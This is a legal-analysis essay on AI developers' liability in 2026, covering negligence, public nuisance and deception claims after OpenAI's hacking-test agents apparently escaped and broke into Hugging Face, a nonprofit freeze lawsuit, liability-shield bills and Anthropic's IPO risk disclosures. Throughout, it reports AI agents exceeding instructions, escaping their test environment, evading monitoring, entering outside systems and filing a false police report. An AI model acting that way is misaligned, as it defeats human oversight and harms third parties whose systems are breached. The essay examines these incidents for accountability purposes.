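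Hand's formula is hard to apply to real cases because no precaution removes a risk completely and nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model will escape. California judges instruct jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would do, and seldom show them an equation. The formula is also unreliable for disasters that could kill thousands of people, where a tiny error in the estimated probability changes the answer. It still explains well why knowledge matters so much.

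In a negligence case, OpenAI could use its publications in its defence. Its June finding that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets, if reasonable, supports a low estimate of the risk. But the finding did not cover the research model, and it became hard to rely on after staff discovered the takeover of the package service on 5 July. From then on, OpenAI was in the same position as the developer on Tuesday, and its precaution would have taken little effort, since it later cut off the tests' outgoing network access within a day.

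A plaintiff might not be able to use that last fact to prove negligence. California's Evidence Code bars evidence of repairs made after an accident when it is offered for that purpose, so that people are not afraid to make them. The plaintiff would need other evidence that OpenAI could have isolated the tests sooner, such as testimony from security engineers.

### Duties that a company takes on by promising

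A developer can also acquire a duty by undertaking a task that others need for their protection. If it does the task badly, the law may hold it liable even if it had no duty to take it on. For example, a lifeguard who volunteers to watch a beach, and whose presence keeps others from watching, can't leave without telling anyone.

A safety framework somewhat resembles such an undertaking, because the developer announces that it will monitor dangerous models. But an announcement alone is seldom enough. The plaintiff generally has to show that the developer carried out the undertaking carelessly and so increased the risk, or that the harm happened because someone relied on the undertaking. A customer who relied on promised monitoring might be able to show this, but Hugging Face probably could not. There is no sign that it left its servers less protected because of anything in the Preparedness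 Framework.

Hugging Face also doesn't need this theory. OpenAI built the agents, removed their safeguards and ran them, so it already had a duty not to create an unreasonable risk to others. The theory would matter more where a developer had little responsibility for a danger before promising to address it, for example by offering to scan other companies' code for flaws.

### What causation still requires

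A warning can prove that OpenAI knew of a danger. To prove that the company's carelessness caused the injury, the plaintiff must also identify something that OpenAI should have done and show that doing it would probably have prevented the harm.

The decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July is the easiest to connect to the attack. Agents reached the internet again the next day and were inside Hugging Face by 11 July, so this attack would very probably not have happened if the tests had not resumed. Weak monitoring is harder to connect to the attack. Better monitoring might have raised an alarm before the break-in, but staff might not have acted on it, since they had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

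OpenAI could also argue that others were at fault, which the autonomy rule still allows, and point to the exposed login keys and other weaknesses on Hugging Face's site. California juries can divide responsibility by percentage, so this argument would be more likely to reduce what OpenAI owed Hugging Face than to eliminate it.

The July attack is a simpler case than most harms that developers warn about, because no outsider acted between OpenAI's tests and the damage. By contrast, if a criminal uses a model to design a virus, a court must ask whether the criminal's choice relieves the developer of responsibility, and whether the criminal could have designed the virus without the model.

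A separate problem is that California negligence law usually does not compensate purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face has a better claim than those businesses did, because agents entered its own servers. A company that only lost sales while Hugging Face cleaned up would probably recover nothing.

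### Public nuisance and what a company knew

The leading Californian case on nuisance and corporate knowledge is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which ten cities and counties sued three companies over lead paint that they, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted for the inside of homes decades earlier. The trial judge ordered the companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing lead hazards. An appeals court upheld most of the finding of liability but limited it to houses built before 1951.

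The court held the companies liable for promoting the paint for indoor use while knowing that this would create a hazard, not merely for making paint that turned out to be poisonous. The companies had to have actually known of the hazard; it was not enough that they should have known. But the cities and counties could prove this knowledge indirectly, through the information circulating in the industry and in medicine at the time. The judges chose the 1951 cut-off because they found too little evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use after 1950. A plaintiff therefore has to show both the harmful conduct and knowledge of the hazard.

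OpenAI's warnings could matter most in this part of Bonta's case. The lawyers in *ConAgra* had to reconstruct what paint makers knew from documents often nearly a century old, whereas OpenAI published what it knew on its website, with dates. The complaint also describes active conduct, since OpenAI chose to remove safeguards and run the tests. OpenAI could stop its agents at any time, while the paint makers had long since lost control of the houses.

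But OpenAI can reply that it knew its models were good at hacking, not that its test environment was likely to let them escape. Bonta must show that it knew both. His complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, which is awkward for him because only ignoring the signs implies that OpenAI knew about the danger. Missing them would be at most careless, which would not satisfy *ConAgra*. The emails in which employees warned executives about poor monitoring could therefore be more useful to the state than any system card.

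The state must also show a substantial interference with a right that the public shares. Hugging Face is one company, and Xinhua reports that the intruders accessed only five customer datasets. Bonta responds that almost anyone who depends on an internet connection is at risk, and at his press conference he warned that AI agents could hack into the power grid, hospitals and banks. These possible harms make the claim broad enough to be public, but also more speculative than the claim in *ConAgra*, where the lead was already on the walls.

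The 80 incidents matter because the main remedy for a nuisance is an order to end it. If the July incident was a single accident and OpenAI has fixed the cause, a judge may find no nuisance left to end. A series of escapes is better evidence of a continuing danger, although the state would have to show how many happened after the repairs.

Courts in other states have resisted extending public nuisance law this far. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not think nuisance law should govern how lawful products are made and sold. OpenAI will surely cite such decisions. But its agents were not for sale, and running a dangerous experiment that affects other people's property is closer to a traditional nuisance than selling opioids is.

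### Assurances that did not match practice

Deception is probably the state's easiest claim to prove. The Unfair Competition Law covers statements that are likely to mislead the public, and a public prosecutor doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any particular person relied on its words. The state also doesn't need to prove what caused the attack. If OpenAI said it constantly monitored its tests but didn't, that statement was misleading even before any agent escaped.

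California's courts have applied this law to statements far removed from ordinary advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit over press releases and letters in which Nike defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court treated them as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political argument, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. OpenAI's blog posts and system cards fit that description fairly well.

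The result will depend on the exact words OpenAI used. A court would probably treat "we take safety seriously" as a general boast that nobody can prove true or false. In December 2025, however, OpenAI named hardened infrastructure, monitoring and egress controls among its precautions, and those claims can be checked. OpenAI could argue that it had all three but they failed, which is different from not having them. The state will therefore want evidence of how little of the research testing OpenAI monitored. OpenAI has already supplied some by acknowledging that it had used its system for monitoring models' reasoning mostly on internal coding work.

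The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is weaker evidence of deception. A company deceives people by staying silent only if it had a duty to speak or had given the impression that its account was complete. Bonta has a good point if OpenAI presented the 27 as a full list, but he may not if it presented them as the serious ones.

Warnings and assurances affect these claims in opposite ways. OpenAI's warning that its models sometimes exceeded their instructions made an attack more foreseeable, but it also made it harder to accuse the company of hiding the danger. Saying that it had monitoring in place made the company sound careful, but gave the state a statement to compare with its practice. A developer that publishes only warnings is still at risk, because describing a grave danger without mentioning safeguards gives a plaintiff much of a negligence case. It can protect itself only by making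 sure the safeguards it describes are running.

### Suits over concealed danger

Other states accuse OpenAI of hiding risks. Florida sued on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. In September the state asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

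Eight more states, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, announced suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states filed separately but coordinated, and that they share counsel and use large identical passages in their complaints. Many of the accusations resemble earlier claims against Meta over harm to children.

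Publication would have helped OpenAI more in these cases than in California's, where Hugging Face could not have chosen to avoid the danger. A parent who reads a clear warning that a chatbot may encourage self-harm can keep a child away from it, so a company that gave that warning prominently has some defense against a charge of concealment.

Federal consumer law makes a similar distinction. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether technology from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers endangers consumers' digital security. Under the commission's governing statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A warning can enable customers to avoid an injury, but it seldom enables bystanders to do so.

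### A general danger and one dangerous user

Most of OpenAI's published warnings are about what an unknown person might do with a model, but two other lawsuits concern people the company allegedly had specific information about.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco over a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, but decided not to contact the police. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman suing under a pseudonym alleges that a former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. She says OpenAI disregarded several warnings about him, including a flag from its own safety system and a report from her.

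The obvious precedent is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision about a patient who told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns of such a threat must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, which may include a duty to warn her. It based this on the special relationship between therapist and patient. It is unsettled whether a company has a comparable relationship with a user of its chatbot. A therapist treats a few dozen people and knows them well, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows them mostly through automated filters.

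Specific knowledge makes action more useful. A name and a transcript give the police someone to visit, which a general warning that AI may help violent people does not. Specific knowledge also makes mistakes more harmful to the people involved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's filters flag 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and that ten of those users go on to hurt someone. Reporting every account would put 9,990 harmless people under suspicion, many of whom were writing fiction or venting. A flag alone may therefore be too weak to justify calling the police. A flag followed by a report from a frightened, named victim is much stronger evidence, which is why Doe's allegations are so damaging if she can prove them.

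OpenAI's position in early July 2026 was closer to these cases than to its general warnings. It knew which group of agents had broken out and what they had taken over, though not that they would attack Hugging Face. Its decision was also easier than that of a company deciding whether to report a customer, because the agents ran on its own computers and it could have kept them switched off without putting anyone under suspicion.

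## The nonprofits' lawsuit against five AI companies

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop five companies from developing more powerful AI. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders, several of whom have said that AI might destroy civilisation.

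### What the nonprofits want

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two requests. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones. As described, the requests would let the companies keep selling existing products.

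Other plaintiffs have asked for less than the nonprofits. OpenAI could satisfy Florida's request by accepting outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the eight states that sued in October want to bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. EconoTimes mentions no similar condition that would let the companies avoid the freeze the nonprofits want.

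The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the two laws Bonta used. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer, whose group LASST had sued OpenAI six weeks earlier.

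Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November. The replies so far come mostly from commentators and from the companies' statements in other disputes.

### What the executives said

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* presents very different kinds of evidence side by side.

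| Source | What the plaintiffs cite | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2015 | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | An offhand prediction |
| Elon Musk, 2014 | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | A metaphor |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | A 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | A personal probability |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | General AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and do harms that "permanently destroy humanity" | A research paper's scenario |
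| Mark Zuckerberg | Superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including keeping control of it | A list of worries |
| Incidents in 2026 | Agents entered or tried to enter outside systems | Observed events |

Altman's remark is the easiest to quote and probably the least useful in court. He made it before OpenAI existed, and he added that "in the meantime, there will be great companies created", which sounds like a joke. Musk's remark about the demon is even older. Both men were evidently worried early, but neither was describing a model that anyone is building now.

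Amodei's figure is more serious because he runs one of the defendants. But it wasn't measured, and nobody can check it against past cases. It covers AI everywhere, including what governments and other companies do, and going "really, really badly" could mean something short of extinction. He also gave AI a 3 in 4 chance of going well, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

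The plaintiffs have a better prediction from Amodei, one with a deadline. In July 2023 he told a Senate hearing that AI might make large-scale biological attacks much easier within two or three years. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help an amateur make a biological weapon. One fairly good forecast doesn't validate the 25% estimate, but it makes his warnings harder to dismiss as salesmanship.

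Google DeepMind's researchers wrote their paper mainly to explain how they hoped to prevent severe harm, and a safety plan has to consider the worst cases. Courts should not treat those cases as admissions that harm is imminent, just as they would not treat a hospital's fire plan as evidence of an imminent fire.

A measured capability is much firmer evidence than any of these statements. In tests with recorded results, OpenAI found that a particular model, Astra, could discover unknown flaws and write working attacks. The incidents the plaintiffs cite are also firm evidence, though they vary greatly in seriousness. They include the Hugging Face attack and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, but also a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These incidents prove that developers' controls sometimes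 fail, but the plaintiffs still need a forecast to argue from them that AI could end humanity.

### From a warning to a duty to stop

The nonprofits' argument, addressed to a developer, runs roughly as follows:

1. You say that the technology you are building could cause a catastrophe.
2. You are in a good position to know.
3. You say that you cannot reliably prevent it.
4. Building more capable systems makes the catastrophe more likely.
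5. Nobody may knowingly expose other people to a grave danger that they cannot reliably prevent.
6. You must therefore stop.

The first premise is true of Anthropic but much less clearly true of Meta, because Zuckerberg listed concerns without estimating their probability. This makes the premise an awkward basis for a legal duty, since his milder wording doesn't make Meta's models any safer.

The companies can respond to the second premise by arguing that a forecast is not an admission. A company admits something when it acknowledges a fact it knows, as OpenAI did when it reported that its agents had entered Hugging Face's servers. California's rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, including forecasts, but the judge still has to decide what they prove. Executives know their models better than outsiders do, but an estimate like Amodei's also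 depends partly on how governments or rivals will behave, and executives have no special knowledge of that.

In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) objects to the third premise because the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. People use aircraft and medicines without being able to predict everything they will do, because they can test, monitor and limit the risks. The objection is fair, but the comparison also helps the nonprofits, because a new medicine needs a regulator's approval before it is sold, while a frontier model doesn't need approval from any American agency. The plaintiffs write that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

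The third premise also holds better for some systems than for others. OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by ordinary means, such as cutting off its tests' outgoing network access. But nobody has a proven method of controlling systems far more capable than people, so the plaintiffs' argument is much stronger for those systems.

More capable models can also reduce some dangers, which complicates the fourth premise. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter predicting more AI-driven cyberattacks and urging stronger defences. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that AI advances were "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses". Mozilla's hundreds of Firefox repairs support that claim. There is no comparable evidence that a better model would help people recover from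 a pandemic it had helped to start, so this reply is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

The fifth premise is too strong. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a risk of death that no driver can reliably prevent, but few people think driving is wrong, because the risk on each trip is tiny and pedestrians benefit from roads too. A more defensible principle is that someone may expose others to a risk of grave harm only if the risk is very small or the people exposed gain enough to justify it, and only if there is no safer way to get the same benefit. A one in four chance of disaster is not very small, so the companies would have to show that the people at risk would benefit enough, for example from new medicines, and that developing AI more slowly would lose too many of those benefits.

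Even if all five premises are true, the sixth follows only if nothing short of stopping would be enough. In the 1970s the Reserve Mining Company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to several towns. A trial judge ordered the plant to close at once. A federal appeals court accepted that the waste threatened people's health, although nobody had proved that it had made anyone ill. But instead of closing the plant immediately, the court gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land.

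A judge who accepted most of the nonprofits' evidence could do something similar by requiring isolated test sites or outside oversight before considering a freeze. A freeze would also do little about some of the harm the plaintiffs describe, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face already existed and a limit on future capability would let OpenAI keep running them.

### Whether a court can order a freeze

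Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. California's voters then limited private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, the same kind of loss that LASST claims. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* supports this argument, but a group whose mission is AI safety may have trouble showing that it diverted resources, because warning people about AI is its ordinary work. Public Citizen, a consumer group with many other causes, seems to have a stronger claim. The loss also has to match the challenged practice, so money spent responding to hacking incidents supports an order about hacking better than an order against superintelligence.

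The nonprofits also need a law that the companies have broken. Hacking is a crime, but no California statute forbids developing artificial general intelligence. To challenge that practice, the nonprofits have to rely on public nuisance or on the vaguer charge that the conduct is unfair. They allege that the companies "knowingly" created technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The executives' statements help the nuisance claim, because *ConAgra* requires actual knowledge of the hazard. California courts have one test for unfairness that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, so the benefits of AI would matter legally as well as ethically.

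California's disclosure law, SB 53, probably does not protect the companies. The state's Supreme Court held in 1999 that a business can escape an unfair competition claim if the legislature has clearly permitted its conduct, but not merely because the legislature has not prohibited it. SB 53 does not declare that building ever more capable models is lawful.

Courts can act before anyone gets hurt, and the Unfair Competition Law covers a person who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. But judges usually require the future harm to be probable, not just feared. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order that closed a chemical waste site above an old coal mine and made its owner dig up the waste, even though the site had not yet injured anyone. One judge added that the more severe a harm would be, the less likely it should have to be before a court steps in. That reasoning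 supports the nonprofits' case, but it doesn't bind a California judge. The Illinois villagers also had experts who could explain how the ground under the site might sink and let the chemicals out. The nonprofits would need similar evidence of how the defendants' next models might cause harm, which an executive's percentage estimate of the risk doesn't provide.

The biggest obstacle may be the view that legislatures should make this kind of decision. In 2001 a California appeals court declined to decide an unfair competition claim about how a health insurer paid for care, because the remedy would have drawn judges into setting economic policy for healthcare. A freeze on AI would draw them much further into policymaking. The judge would have to decide, for instance, whether a model that is better at biology and worse at coding counts as "more capable", then supervise five of the world's largest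 technology developers. Claims Journal reports that the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of losing ground to China. A state judge who ordered a freeze would in effect be overruling that choice.

The nonprofits can answer that legislatures have had the chance to act. Congress has not regulated the technology, though ABC News suggests that this may change now that Democrats have won control. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, has no mandatory timeline and no sanctions, according to EconoTimes. J.B. Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI policy, argued in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that the Hugging Face attack should end the illusion that voluntary schemes can replace government action. If their industry lobbied against the bills, developers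 are also in a weak position to say that elected officials should decide. But a legislature's failure to act does not give a judge the power to act for it. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but the case for this particular order considerably harder to make, which seems right.

### The defence of staying at the frontier

If the suit fails because of standing or judicial restraint, the companies will still have to answer morally, if not legally, whether someone who sincerely believes that an activity may kill a great many people can justify continuing it by having said so.

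An executive who gives odds of disaster is like a chemist who runs an experiment in her flat, thinks there is a one in four chance that it will burn down the building, and pins a notice in the lobby saying so. The notice is better than silence, because some neighbours can move out and others can call the fire brigade. But they haven't agreed to the experiment, and those who can't leave are in as much danger as before. Nor can she say afterwards that she didn't realise the risk. If the executive means the odds he gives, he needs a justification for going on other than having warned people.

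Careful developers usually justify continuing by pointing to their rivals. Suppose the chemist knows that several neighbours are running the same experiment less carefully and won't stop if she does. By continuing, she may learn how to put out the fire and persuade the others to use her methods. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause.

The argument works only if the company lowers the total risk by staying. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if all the leading companies carry on. If one careful company stops alone, the others lose its safety research and its example, but they also have one fewer competitor to race against, so the chance might rise to 21% or fall to 19%. The company does good by staying if the chance would otherwise rise, but if it would fall, the company makes a disaster more likely while believing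 the opposite. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so a company that wants to stay will find it easy to believe that staying reduces the risk.

The industry's history is a reason to be suspicious of this defence. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI. Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, which they wanted to be more careful, and Musk later started his own company, again citing safety. Each founder could sincerely claim to be the responsible one, and each added another competitor. This doesn't prove that any of them was wrong, and Anthropic's safety work might never have happened otherwise. But the defence is too easy to use if every developer can make it at once.

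A developer that relies on it should at least be able to say what would change its mind, and should want a limit that binds everyone. Some chief executives support slowing down, ABC News reports, and Amodei has argued for it at length. But ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit claiming that four developers broke the law by agreeing to slow their work. A company could therefore be sued for continuing and also for slowing down jointly with its competitors.

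An order like the one the nonprofits want would remove much of that dilemma, because it would bind all five defendants on the same day without any agreement between them. None could then say that it had to continue because the other four would. They could still point to developers the order doesn't cover, especially in China, but that defence would depend on how far behind those developers are and how long a freeze would last.

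## Publication as a defence against liability

In the California lawsuits, plaintiffs are using OpenAI's publications as evidence against it. Two American bills would instead give a developer a liability shield, meaning protection from some lawsuits, if it had published certain documents. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, covers mass-casualty disasters. The federal RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, covers mistakes by AI that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. Neither bill has become law.

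### What each bill requires

The terms below come from the texts of two bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) and the U.S. Congress's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025).

| | Illinois SB 3444 | Federal RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Documents to publish | A safety and security protocol, and a transparency report when the model is released | A model card, a model specification, and a guide for professionals to known limitations and failures |
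| Harms covered | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting alone in a way that would be a crime for a person | Errors by an AI product while a licensed professional is using it to serve a client |
| Conduct that forfeits protection | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly | Recklessness or wilful misconduct, or failing to update the documents within 30 days if this causes a later harm |
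| What the developer may black out | Anything necessary for model security, trade secrets or proprietary information | In the specification, only trade secrets unrelated to safety, with a written reason for each |

Both bills would block ordinary negligence claims. A plaintiff would usually have to prove that the developer was at least reckless, meaning that it knew about a serious risk and took it without justification. This is much harder to prove than negligence.

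SB 3444 requires very little in return for protection from liability. The developer's protocol need only give "a high-level summary" of seven subjects, including its tests, thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, and the bill sets no standard for any of them. The developer must have followed the protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model, so it could apparently abandon the monitoring it had promised to do after release and still be protected. It also doesn't have to publish anything new about a model if it reasonably expects no material difference from one it has already evaluated.

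A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Code of Practice, letting a federal agency test its models, or complying with a similar law in another state. Illinois would therefore have protected the leading developers mostly for documents that California and the European code already required of them.

The RISE Act requires more. The model specification includes the hidden instructions that a product receives before a user types anything, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to people who rate the model's answers. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. This standard isn't high if the whole industry publishes little, but a company that publishes much less than its rivals could lose its protection.

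### A published finding and no safeguard

Suppose a developer tests a new model and announces that it could help a person with basic training make a known virus. The developer then releases the model without a filter for such requests. A year later a man uses the model to make the virus, and 150 people die.

Under SB 3444 this is a critical harm, and the developer has published both documents. It has probably followed its protocol too, because the bill requires only an "illustrative summary" of what the developer *may* do when a model reaches a threshold. The victims' families can win only if they prove recklessness. The published finding helps them because it shows the developer knew about the risk. The developer would reply that it had weighed the risk against the model's benefits, or that similar models were already available, and a jury might accept that.

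A less careful company could be better protected. Suppose a rival runs a few easy tests on an equally dangerous model, misses the danger and publishes a bland report. If the same disaster follows, the rival has been careless, but it didn't know about the risk. Unless it avoided looking on purpose, the families will struggle to prove recklessness. A law meant to reward publication should not leave the company with the more honest report worse off.

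SB 3444 protects the developer only when the harm is very large. If the virus had killed 90 people and injured nobody else, SB 3444 would not have applied, and every family could have sued for negligence.

The RISE Act would not protect the developer in this case, because the man was not a licensed professional serving a client. The families could sue under ordinary state law and cite the published finding.

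The result changes if the finding is about professional work. Suppose the developer publishes that its model sometimes misplaces the decimal point in drug doses, but doesn't fix the fault. A doctor copies a dose without checking it, and a patient dies. If the developer published the required documents and was not reckless, the family can't recover damages from the developer, but they can still sue the doctor. This is easier to defend than SB 3444, because the warning reached someone who could act on it. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) makes that case for Lummis's bill, and quotes her as saying that it "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI".

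But if the developer could fix the fault cheaply, it makes little sense to rely on thousands of doctors to catch it. The 30-day limit also leaves a gap. If the developer discovers the fault after release and a patient dies ten days later, the developer is still protected even if it has told nobody, unless a court considers its silence reckless.

### Support and opposition

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. An Anthropic representative called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that the law often holds companies liable for highly dangerous activities regardless of fault, so requiring intent or recklessness sets a very low standard for them. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills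 to increase developers' liability, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible".

OpenAI changed its position a month later. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony from Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been silent about the safe harbor. Her explanation is hard to accept because the safe harbor was almost the whole bill. SB 3444 made publishing a condition of protection, but set no penalty for failing to publish. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

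The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the legislature's page on *SB3444* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 instead, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the new law requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and independent auditors to check every year that the developers comply with them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and audits begin a year later, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Injured people can't sue under the act, but that does not by itself prevent them from suing for negligence.

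The RISE Act has been much less contested. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a liability shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed it, with the reservation that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting ordinary liability. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025, but PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still lists it as in committee.

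### Warnings to investors

In securities law, a warning already protects the company that publishes it. A company selling shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing the main risks of buying them. Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in it, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

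*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, has the capacity to cover.

A detailed warning can protect a company from liability for a prediction that turns out to be wrong. In the late 1980s Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City sold bonds with a prospectus stating that its owners believed it would earn enough to pay its debts. It didn't, and the bondholders sued. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1993 because the prospectus had also explained in detail why the casino might fail, including its lack of any operating history. A general remark that investments are risky would not have been enough,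 because the court required warnings that matched the prediction. Congress wrote a similar protection into law in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on the protection developed by judges for its registration statement.

The rule is fair to investors because they can act on the warning. Someone who thinks an uninsurable disaster is too likely can refuse to buy the shares or offer less for them. The disaster's victims would have had no such choice, so a warning that protects the company against its shareholders could hurt it in a suit brought by the victims.

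Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second kind of prospectus for AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. The filing's length is weak evidence against them. A company can be sued for leaving out an important risk, and adding another paragraph takes almost no effort, so lawyers have a strong reason to add it.

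The filing also gives Anthropic some freedom to be careful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports the filing's warning that the company may delay, restrict or cancel a release for safety reasons, and that this could hurt its competitive position. An investor who read that would have trouble claiming that the delay Anthropic announced in November came without warning.

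### Calling a risk hypothetical after it has happened

A warning can mislead investors if the event it describes has already occurred. In 1996 a New York judge compared such a warning to telling a fellow hiker about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed, although those risk factors described such problems only as possibilities. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those reports. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

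Facebook lost a similar appeal in 2023. It had warned in its annual report for 2016 that misuse of people's data could harm its business, when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that a statement about what could happen implies nothing about what has happened. The appeals court disagreed, even though the harm to Facebook's business was not yet apparent. The Supreme Court heard the case in November 2024 but dismissed it that month without deciding the question, so the appeals court's ruling still applies in California.

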